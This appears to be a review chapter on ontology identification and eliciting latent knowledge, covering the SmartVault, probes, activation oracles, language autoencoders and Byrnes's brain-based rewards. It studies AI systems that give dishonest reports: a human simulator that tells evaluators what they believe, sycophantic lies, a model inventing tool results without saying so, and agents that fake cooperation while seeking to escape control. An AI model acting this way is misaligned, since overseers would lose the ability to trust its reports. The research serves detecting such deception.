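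Some recent agents revise their own categories as they work. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes one that plays the puzzle games of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. It infers object types from what it observes, and writes one program to predict the effects of its actions and another to represent the reward. A change in the object types could therefore require a change in the reward program. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), an agent builds a symbolic model of its environment and sets itself practice problems, whose goals can use only predicates already in the model. Such an agent can drop a practice goal that stops making sense after a revision, but it would have to keep a goal that a person gave it.

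### De Blanc's mapping

The fruit robot's designers could compare the two versions because both had sorted the same fruits. De Blanc proposed a method for cases where only the structure of the two models is available. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a table *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state.

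The method looks for a mapping φ from the new model's states to the old model's, and another mapping, ψ, in the opposite direction. Both can be probabilistic. If *U* is the old utility function, the new utility of a state is the average of *U* over the old states that φ assigns to it. A good pair of mappings lets each model stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one should be able to translate the state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate back. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimise the total mismatch

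Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ),

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and *D* adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns of two tables.

In de Blanc's example, an agent stands in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best mapping that a computer search found. The third column gives the resulting utilities, and the last column gives the utilities that the same mapping would produce for a different goal, in which each old square is worth 1 more than the square to its left.

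| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still heads for the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it works only for models of this type and takes too much computation for large ones. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Even for the corridor, the search got stuck on several inferior mappings, and the mapping in the table was the best from ten runs.

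Colthurst (2013) objected that a utility function carried over in this way may not be the one the agent's designers would want. Suppose a robot's world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and each position's value is its number. The robot then learns to distinguish 100 positions, ten for each old one. If each new position gets the value of the old one it belongs to, positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, so a robot that was supposed to reach the end of the line has no reason to go beyond 90.

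Colthurst would instead consider every utility function whose average over each group of ten matches the old value, and pick the one that best satisfies some general preferences, such as smoothness, symmetry and simplicity. The straight line (*x* − 4.5)/10 meets the averaging condition and rewards every step. A commenter replied that de Blanc's mappings are probabilistic, so they can blur the stairs. The last column of the corridor table shows some blurring, although the steps are still uneven. But Colthurst's method needs a source for the general preferences. His example is a robot that its designers made cautious about gambling with one resource, and that then discovers another. The structure of the two models doesn't determine whether the robot should be equally cautious with the new resource.

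### Values that refer to a person's own model

De Blanc's agent starts with a model that its programmers wrote and understand, but we have no such model for human values. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables, things they infer from their senses but don't observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another system's model, correspond to these variables.

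Wentworth's opening example is an AI system that learns a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. If a genocide happens but doesn't appear in the pictures, the person doesn't object. The system could conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news, when the person actually cares about the killings themselves, including any they will never hear about.

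The system therefore shouldn't optimise the person's estimate of how well things are going. But it can optimise the real state of affairs only if the person's concepts refer to something real, and some don't. If somebody values the happiness of ghosts, an accurate model of the world contains nothing for the system to improve. Wentworth concludes that the system has no good option, because its predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's model, and the variables that the person's values depend on may not be defined if it uses a better one. A concept like "tree" is less of a problem, because trees form a repeating pattern that even an alien would find useful for making predictions.

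Abram Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), gives a less exotic example. People talk about depression as a single condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose people could only think of it as one thing, while an AI system modelled all the separate problems. The detailed model should make the AI better at helping, but it has no variable for depression that the AI could reduce. The AI should not settle for convincing people that depression has been cured.

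Wentworth's approach is to look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that no good translation may exist, in which case the system should not just act on the best available one, and suggests judging the system from the person's point of view. A patient can believe that a psychiatrist's assessment of their depression is more accurate than their own without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. Similarly, a system could aim to use models that people have good reason to think track what they care about. The standard would be agreement with the true value as people conceive of it, rather than with people's own estimates, because a system could match those estimates by deceiving people.

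### When a translation must exist

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the condition under which one agent can be sure that a second agent's model contains the first agent's concept. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each uses a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the two parts, so that anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about *X*₂ by looking at *X*₁. Without knowing which variable Bob uses, Alice can be certain that it determines hers if, and only if, hers can also be worked out from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone.

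The condition is sufficient because anything that both parts reveal is information they share, and all the information they share must pass through Bob's variable. It is necessary because Bob might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, so Alice's must be computable from either. In Wentworth's box of gas, the temperature approximately meets the condition, because any sizeable region reveals it. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

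This gives part of the natural abstraction hypothesis firmer support, but such variables don't always exist. A bruise inside one half of a fruit, for example, may leave no trace in the other half, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another agent's model of the two halves will include it. Where the guarantee holds, Bob's variable contains the information Alice needs, but she still has to find out how to extract it, which is the diamond maximizer's problem of unknown representation.

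### One problem or several

Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is a collection of problems that need different tools. The easiest are simple reductions, in which a law links each old category to a new one, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. Multiple realizability is harder, because one category corresponds to many things at a lower level. Different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes, and different patterns of brain activity can amount to pain. In the hardest cases, the new theory replaces the old concepts altogether, as Einstein's theory replaced Newton's concept of mass. More data won't settle these cases, because both theories can account for many of the same observations.

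In other cases, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. Whether a gesture is an insult depends on the culture, and the meaning of "person" has changed over the centuries. Pärnpuu thinks a system could learn such categories from how people speak and behave, although a system that had learned "person" in a slave-owning society would have learned something terrible. Pärnpuu also cites Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that a system that fails outside its training environment is going through an ontological crisis, because the regularities it relied on have disappeared. If so, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had a problem similar to the diamond maximizer's, even though its model of the game may not have changed.

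The classification makes the problem look more manageable, since many everyday goals may need only the easier kinds of translation. But most real cases mix several kinds, as Pärnpuu acknowledges, and a system would first have to recognise which kinds were involved.

Even an easy reduction can involve a value judgment. Once the diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons and slowly decays into nitrogen. De Blanc's method would probably map both kinds to the old category "carbon" if they behaved alike in the two models, which would settle the question before anyone had considered it. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Biologists can describe a chimpanzee's brain and abilities in detail, but that doesn't determine how much people should care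 about chimpanzees. The machine could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would then need a definition of "programmer" that also still works when its model changes.

### Whether a finite set of examples is enough

Alignment researchers disagree about whether an automatic method could find a human concept inside a system's model using only a limited set of examples. The case against it starts with two requirements for the classifier that the method learns from easy cases, which people can label correctly. The classifier must never give a false positive, and to be useful it must correctly identify at least one positive case outside the easy set. Its new answers can then serve as training examples when the method runs again. If the method can always add at least one more case, the process continues until it has answered every question about the concept.

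A few easy examples probably couldn't teach this much, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body could no longer use ordinary food. Turning a diamond into its mirror image would do no harm. Examples of healthy dogs and intact diamonds don't show that mirroring matters for one and not for the other.

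Critics of the argument reply that a concept doesn't need an answer in every case. The classifier could call the mirrored dog ambiguous, and a system that acts only on a clear yes would avoid such plans. The critics also think many cases have clear answers even though people can't check them, and that a method could cover those cases and then stop. Supporters respond that knowing where to stop also requires knowing what people value. They concede that they have no formal proof, and they have not shown that repeating the method would reach every case.

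Examples can also be insufficient when the ontologies match. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. Even then, if the developers' feedback is right throughout training but would be wrong in some later situation, training may produce a human simulator instead of an honest reporter. That result applies to training that depends only on the system's behaviour, and the argument about easy cases applies only to automatic methods. Neither rules out people studying a system's model piece by piece and identifying their own concepts in it.

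## The SmartVault: asking a system what it knows in human terms

The diamond maximizer would have to find diamonds in its own model of the world before it could make more of them. Answering a question about a single diamond is a more modest task. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train an AI system to answer such a question honestly when they can't check the answer themselves. They named the ELK problem and introduced the direct translator and the human simulator.

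### A predictor and a reporter

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many other sensors and machines, and is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system uses a predictor, a network that takes in the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that will follow. People rate predicted videos by how safe the diamond looks. The system learns to predict these ratings and searches for actions that should lead to a high one.

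Some of the actions it finds may be too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera replay old footage, and the predicted video would look as good as one in which the diamond was safe. The robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball had learned a simple trick of this kind.

The predictor has to take the swap into account to predict such a video correctly, so Christiano and colleagues say that it "knows" about the swap. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but one of their criteria is that something in the predictor's computation reliably correlates with the diamond's real location, and that this improves the predictions.

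A capable enough system might find a way around however many cameras developers install, so the report proposes adding a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't label the cases that matter most, so they train the reporter on easy ones. For example, they could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious.

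To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the person reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities for each link. Real networks are messier, but a training method meant to work in general should also work in this simple case.

Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, recording what is there. The person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which of the person's values covers that location. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer without using the points.

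| What happens | What the camera shows | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | Empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A thief works behind a fake screen that slips | Diamond, then the edge of the screen | Yes | No | No |
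| A thief replays old footage flawlessly | Diamond | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the labels don't distinguish between them. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, just as they favoured "pick red" when the labeller judged by colour.

### Why better labels may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues tested possible solutions on paper, in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it would fail. The breaker's case only has to be possible, not likely, so a method that fails the test could still work in practice. The researchers chose this strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after systems surpass people.

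In one proposal, the builder has the vault's operator write the labels, because the operator knows which trick they used. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will contradict the operator's label. But a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all 100, will match the label and still miss an attack that uses physics unknown to people.

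AI assistants could teach people more physics. The breaker replies that training a network may produce predictive knowledge with less computation than any process people can follow, so the predictor could stay ahead on the same computing budget. The builder then suggests searching directly for the changes to people's own model of the world that would most improve its predictions. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video but couldn't tell whether the diamond was safe, so they would again face the problem of ontology identification.

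### Penalties on the human simulator

If the labels can't distinguish the two reporters, something else about them might. Developers can train the reporter to minimise

error + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. When two reporters make equally few errors, the one with the lower penalty wins. The difficulty is to find a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

A penalty on complexity can favour the direct translator, which only has to define a few human concepts in the predictor's terms, over the human simulator, which has to model everything a person might infer from a video. But the length of the simulator's model, *H*, depends only on the person, while the length of the translation, *T*, depends on how far the predictor's ontology is from the person's. The number of people in a room is easy to define if the predictor represents solid objects, but the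 definition gets longer if it represents molecules, longer still for atoms, and even longer for physical fields. Once *T* exceeds *H*, the penalty favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that physics has a limited number of levels, but they expect that other differences between ontologies could also make translation more complicated.

Another option is to penalise computation. In the example with points in space, a vault 10 metres long, wide and high contains a billion points if they are 1 centimetre apart, and a trillion if they are 1 millimetre apart. The instruction to search all the points is just as short at the finer spacing, so the translator's complexity barely changes. But the search takes a thousand times as much work, while a human simulator's work stays the same.

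The direct translator also has an advantage because it can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while a human simulator has to infer the situation again from the video, as a person would. If the training questions made this inference hard enough, direct translation would take less computation. The breaker replies that the questions may not be hard enough, and that some hard questions don't help. For instance, both reporters might fail to answer a question about the contents of an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive than the one against the complexity penalty, and leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could overcome it.

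Developers could also penalise a reporter for using variables that come late in the predictor's computation. The predictor generates the video last, so a reporter that needs it has to wait for the whole computation. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that rips an hour later. A direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has predicted it, but a human simulator has to wait until the predictor has predicted whether the screen rips.

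The counterexample is a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter finishes before the direct translator and gives the wrong answer when the thief takes the diamond.

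Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. A human simulator would work with almost any predictor because it needs only the video, while a translation fits only one. But a human simulator could evade this penalty by memorising a description of its own predictor and answering nonsensically when attached to any other, which is easy if the description is short. Their last idea was to compare answers across similar situations. A reporter that mentions tampering when the screen rips, but not in an almost identical case where it holds, is probably simulating a person. A reporter might learn to pass these checks too, though Christiano and colleagues say their argument for this is far from conclusive.

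### Kinds of mismatch

Several of these counterexamples depend on a large gap between the predictor's ontology and the person's. In the usual example, a person thinks of solid objects while the predictor models atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but don't think it is very likely. The predictor could also work at a higher level than people do. It might forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

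They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's categories are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones and may not look like categories to a person. They point to large language models, where researchers could recognise some of the internal structure but could not make sense of much of it. The vision models that Mahner and colleagues analysed show a similar mixture, since many of the dimensions found in only one model had no theme that people could recognise.

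Christiano and colleagues were very unsure how much this matters, writing that ontology identification might make up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They expected much of the rest to come from learned optimisation, in which training produces a network that does its own learning or pursues its own goals. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists that would work in every case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, still treats the problem as unsolved.

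### Honest answers and imperfect evaluators

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets that add variables for an agent's decisions and rewards. A variable is observable for an agent if the agent has direct access to it when deciding, and latent otherwise. Developers can base rewards only on what they observe, so they can't directly reward correct answers about variables that are latent for them.

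An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's best guess. More exactly, the answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if

*P*_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *P*_A(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every other answer *y′*,

where *P*_A is the probability according to the agent's own model and *o* is what the agent observes. For example, a football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. Rewarding truthful answers would encourage honesty, because an agent maximises its chance of being right by giving its best guess. But an evaluator who doesn't know the truth can only reward answers that match the evaluator's own best guess.

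The paper also defines goal misgeneralization formally. It occurs when an agent behaves optimally for the training reward *U* throughout training, but in new situations behaves optimally for some other reward and very badly by *U*'s standard. Real agents, such as the one that ran past the coin, fit this definition only approximately. Like Shah and colleagues' definition, it covers a fruit-picking robot that can feel softness but picks by colour, and not one that senses only colour.

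One theorem in the paper concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes. If *E* is the answer the evaluator considers correct, mistakes are learnable when, in some training situation, the most probable values of *E* and *Y* differ given what the agent observes. Suppose the agent can recognise a certain kind of fake diamond. If such fakes fool the evaluator 40% of the time, "fake" is still the answer most likely to earn the reward, but if they fool the evaluator 60% of the time, the agent is more likely to earn it by answering "real".

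According to the theorem, if an evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every agent that behaves optimally in training is dishonest. Such an agent is what the paper calls an evaluation simulator, which is like a human simulator except that the evaluator it simulates need not be human. Random mistakes don't have this effect unless they are frequent enough to change which answer gets more reward. The theorem relies on some technical conditions and assumes that the agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator. Lang and Forré's proposal, which uses the evaluator's beliefs to interpret feedback, would change that reward.

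### What the impossibility theorem covers

The impossibility theorem assumes a better evaluator, one who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An agent could be rewarded for giving the most probable true answer or for agreeing with the evaluator. In training, the same behaviour is best for both rewards, so an agent could be pursuing either. When the evaluator is wrong, the two rewards favour different answers. So if training might produce any agent that behaves optimally in training, it might produce an evaluation simulator.

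The theorem covers only training that is indifferent between equally capable agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines this to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. The theorem therefore shows that developers have no guarantee of an honest agent unless they know something about which agents their method favours, but it does not give the probability of getting a dishonest one.

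The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as ruling out certainty for any feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour. But training that evaluates agents only on their behaviour can still favour some agents over others that behave the same way, for instance because it tends to find simpler networks. If developers could show that this tendency favoured honest agents, the training would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. Christiano and colleagues were looking for such a tendency when they tried penalties.

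The theorem assumes that the agent and the developers share the same variables, so the only uncertainty is whether the agent will report a variable's value honestly. In the SmartVault, the predictor may have no variable for the diamond. Such an ontology mismatch is a further difficulty that the theorem leaves out. The paper acknowledges this and asks what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's model of the world.

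Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to influence what a model learns by telling it how good its evaluator is. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator. When the model is deployed, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training, in the hope that the model will behave as such an evaluator would want.

In one experiment, a small language model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for calling it wrong and *s* points for calling it correct. The value of *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt indicated how easily the evaluator was swayed. When tested with a label for an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers over nine runs, compared with 47.9% for a model trained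 without labels. However, three of the nine runs did not reduce this error.

The average improvement is large, but the task was easier than ELK because training included evaluators who rewarded the truth. Whenever *s* was below 1, the truthful answer earned more. In the SmartVault, a perfect fake would fool every available evaluator, and a model could interpret "an evaluator who can't be fooled" in several ways that fit its training.

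### Reading a network's internal states

Developers can also look for knowledge inside the network instead of relying on its answers. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the network's activations, the numbers in its internal representation, while it processes statements they know to be true or false. They fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w** · **h** + *b* is positive for the activations **h** of true statements and negative for those of false ones. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), earlier experiments with "quirky" language models showed that probes can recover correct answers from a model's activations even when its written answers are wrong.

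It is less certain that a probe will still work on new kinds of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, they scored negated statements almost exactly backwards, rating false ones as true and true ones as false. A probe that detects whether the words belong together would do this, because it would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same high score. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but someone who had tested only statements without "not" would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

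*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for one of five types of truth usually worked on the others, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. This gap matters for ELK because a human simulator also tells people what they already believe. The probes transferred better to sycophancy in base models than in chat models, which suggests that the later training of chat models separates sycophantic lies from other falsehoods inside the network.

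A probe gives only a number, but newer tools produce sentences. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. Such oracles can recover information that is absent from the text the model was reading, although *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that an oracle may develop blind spots for the information it is supposed to reveal. As with the SmartVault's reporter, researchers can train oracles only on cases where they know what the activations contain, and have to hope that the oracles generalise to the rest.

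Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for such labels in the main stage of training. They trained two language models together. One turns an activation *h* into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If *ĥ* is the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

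‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

Researchers measure success as the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions explain. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Before this training, the researchers taught both models the format using text summaries written by another language model.

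The method has already helped developers find faulty training data. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

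Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested more directly whether the descriptions reveal knowledge that a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, the model did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone, so these questions would not reveal hidden knowledge in a frontier model.

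Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where the model invented a result without saying so. Some of the descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the network represented the result as made up. How often such phrases appeared varied greatly between training runs, so they did not use this test to compare versions of the method. They improved several other scores by drawing on more layers and earlier parts of the text, and by rewarding claims that a language model could verify. But a language model can't check the claims that matter most in ELK, because nobody can verify them.

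### When a wrong translation fits

A translation can agree with every answer that people have checked and still be wrong. Suppose there are a million possible ways to read "the diamond is there" from a network's internal state, and each has an independent 50% chance of matching any checked yes-or-no answer. After 10 checks, nearly 1,000 will still fit by luck, and after 20 checks about one will. More checks soon remove these coincidences, but they can't remove a human simulator, because it systematically matches every answer that people get right.

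Reconstructing activations tests a description against the network instead of against human answers. But Bazzani and Mossing point out that a description could do well on this test by repeating the text that the model was reading. They also found that longer training made the descriptions worse at revealing some kinds of information, even as reconstruction kept improving.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee plausible descriptions. It compares an autoencoder trained in the usual way with one that began with deliberately false descriptions. After training, the first explained 70% of the variation in the activations and the second 68%. But a language model that checked their claims against the text judged 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims implausible. It judged only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, down from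 21% before the main stage of training.

One likely explanation is that both kinds of description usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which provides much of the information needed for reconstruction. False claims may also follow a pattern that the second model learns to decode. If every text about dogs led to a claim about cats, "cats" would work as a code for "dogs". The experiment used a small, older model and little training data. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Yet it was worse at reconstructing activations than the small model's autoencoders, so a better reconstruction score doesn't mean a more accurate description.

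Changing the network's state gives stronger evidence that a description is right. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, a description of its activations mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing "rabbit" and its rhymes with "mouse" and its rhymes. They then reconstructed the activations from both versions and added the difference to the network's state. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though this worked only about half the time. If the description had merely correlated with the planned rhyme, editing it would probably not have had this effect. The test shows that the network used something close to what the description named, but it requires a prediction about behaviour that people can check. For beliefs that don't show in behaviour, such as a model's suspicion that it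 is being tested, the researchers acknowledge that they have no ground truth.

Another approach does not require developers to find the predictor's concept of a diamond or translate it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from 2022, proposes to explain why the predictor's output shows a diamond in cases where the diamond really is safe. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. In a new case, developers would check whether this explanation still holds. If a thief swapped the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video would look the same, but the arrangement of atoms would not have been stable, so the check would flag the case.

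This approach would deal with the human simulator, because a faked video and a genuine one have different causes inside the predictor even when people can't tell them apart. But it needs a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations in large networks, and the Center had neither. An alarm would also show only that something was unusual, so a harmless new way of keeping the diamond safe could set it off.

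Even a perfect method might not find one correct translation for every question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that many slightly different propositions can describe the same belief, and that there may be no deeper fact about which of them a person or system holds. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that answers not be unambiguously wrong. If a thief has taken the diamond out of the country, "it is still on the pedestal" is wrong under any reasonable translation. The question of whether people are safe has many more borderline cases, and it may be harder to say what the system's model implies about them.

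## How the brain ties drives to learned concepts, and proposals to copy it

The developers of the diamond maximizer and the SmartVault would have to find a human concept inside a machine's learned model of the world. The brain already solves a similar problem. Newborns have drives such as hunger and fear, but no concept of an insult. Insults hurt them once they have learned the concept, so the brain must have some way to connect it to an innate reaction.

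Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes an explanation of how the brain ties drives to learned concepts in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), and thinks AI developers could learn from it. Other researchers want to copy the brain more directly, by training AI systems on recordings of brain activity so that the systems perceive the world more as people do.

### A learned model and innate drives

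Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random connections and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by his estimate. It builds a model of the world by finding patterns in sensory input, then patterns in those patterns. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits follow genetic instructions. It triggers innate reactions and supplies the rewards that teach the learning subsystem what to seek and avoid.

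The genome can't wire a learned concept to a drive, because it can't specify in advance which neurons will represent that concept. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that her listener is stupid. The listener's brain represents the remark as a pattern of activity that depends on what they have learned about Rita, politics and conversation. Somehow this pattern has to trigger an innate circuit for the desire to be liked. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

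### From a crude detector to a learned concept

Byrnes's solution starts with simple innate detectors. The steering subsystem has its own sensory input, and a part of the midbrain called the superior colliculus can pick out patterns such as a scuttling, spider-like shape. A detector like this makes mistakes, and may respond to a centipede but miss a venomous spider that sits still.

The detector's signal then trains a predictor, a small group of neurons that receives activity from the learned model and learns to anticipate the signal. In the simplest version, *c* is a list showing how active each concept is, *w* is a list of weights, and the prediction is *w* · *c*. If the steering subsystem's actual signal is *y*, the weights change by

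η(*y* − *w* · *c*)*c*,

where η is the learning rate. Concepts that are active when the detector fires gain weight. The predictor can later respond when somebody mentions a spider behind the listener's back, although the detector has nothing to respond to. According to *Big picture of motivation*, another post by Byrnes, the brain may have hundreds or thousands of predictors, each for a different signal.

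Goslings, for example, follow whatever mother-like object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, which is normally their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a detector responding to a wide range of objects trains a predictor to recognise the particular one in view. After this period, the learning rate η drops to zero and the gosling keeps following that object. The learned category is much more precise than the detector that trained it, but it is permanently wrong if the object was a boot.

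No detector can sense another person's pain. Byrnes proposes that one set of predictors learns about feelings from a person's own body. These predictors receive input only from the part of the learned model that represents bodily feelings, and they update only while the person is attending to those feelings. In this way, a predictor finds the learned concept of a feeling such as pain. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, the tool researchers use to look for truth in a language model's activations.

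Suppose somebody then notices that Zoe is wincing. An innate detector for human faces or voices triggers a reflex that briefly disconnects the model of feelings from the observer's own body. The concept of the feeling that best fits what the observer knows about Zoe becomes active, and the predictor responds to it as it would to the observer's own pain. A gate that opens only during this reflex passes the predictor's signal to the steering subsystem. The signal indicates how Zoe seems to feel, and the subsystem can combine it with whether Zoe is a friend or an enemy to produce a reward.

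This mechanism implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think. The steering subsystem has no innate signal for saxophones, for example, so it can't respond directly to the observer's thought that Zoe is looking at one.

### Which parts have evidence behind them

Experiments support the claim that specific cells in the steering subsystem control specific drives. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews studies in which stimulating particular groups of these cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous. It also describes recent mouse brain atlases, which show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons but repeats largely the same types.

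Chen and Macosko explain this with the same two subsystems. A general learning algorithm can grow by adding copies of a standard unit, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuit. The atlases are consistent with this explanation, but counting cell types doesn't show how a learned concept comes to affect a drive.

Byrnes is most confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the basic predictors. Nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from other things, for example when mating or caring for young, so they must have some way to detect them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he says he feels "pretty good" about two newer ideas, the use of attention to control learning and the mechanism for recognising other people's feelings. He considers the circuits for particular instincts, such as compassion and spite, speculative and at best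 oversimplified.

Several parts of Byrnes's account have no known location in the brain. He thinks the predictors for bodily feelings might be in the medial prefrontal cortex, the insula or several other places. He suggests looking for the reflex by finding an innate face detector, tracing its connections and studying each target. The account also depends on the cortex learning its concepts from scratch, and Byrnes accepts that someone could reject this premise instead of adopting his solution.

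### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes applies the account to future AI systems that learn as the brain does. Almost all rewards in reinforcement learning depend only on an agent's behaviour and its results, so a penalty for lying works like a penalty for getting caught lying. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught, and eventually to act cooperative while looking for chances to escape control.

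In Byrnes's account, human compassion also depends on thoughts. A person can feel bad about a friend's suffering even when the friend is far away and will never find out what the person did. Byrnes describes this as a rudimentary form of interpretability built into the reward, since the predictors detect what a person is thinking about and the reward depends on what they detect.

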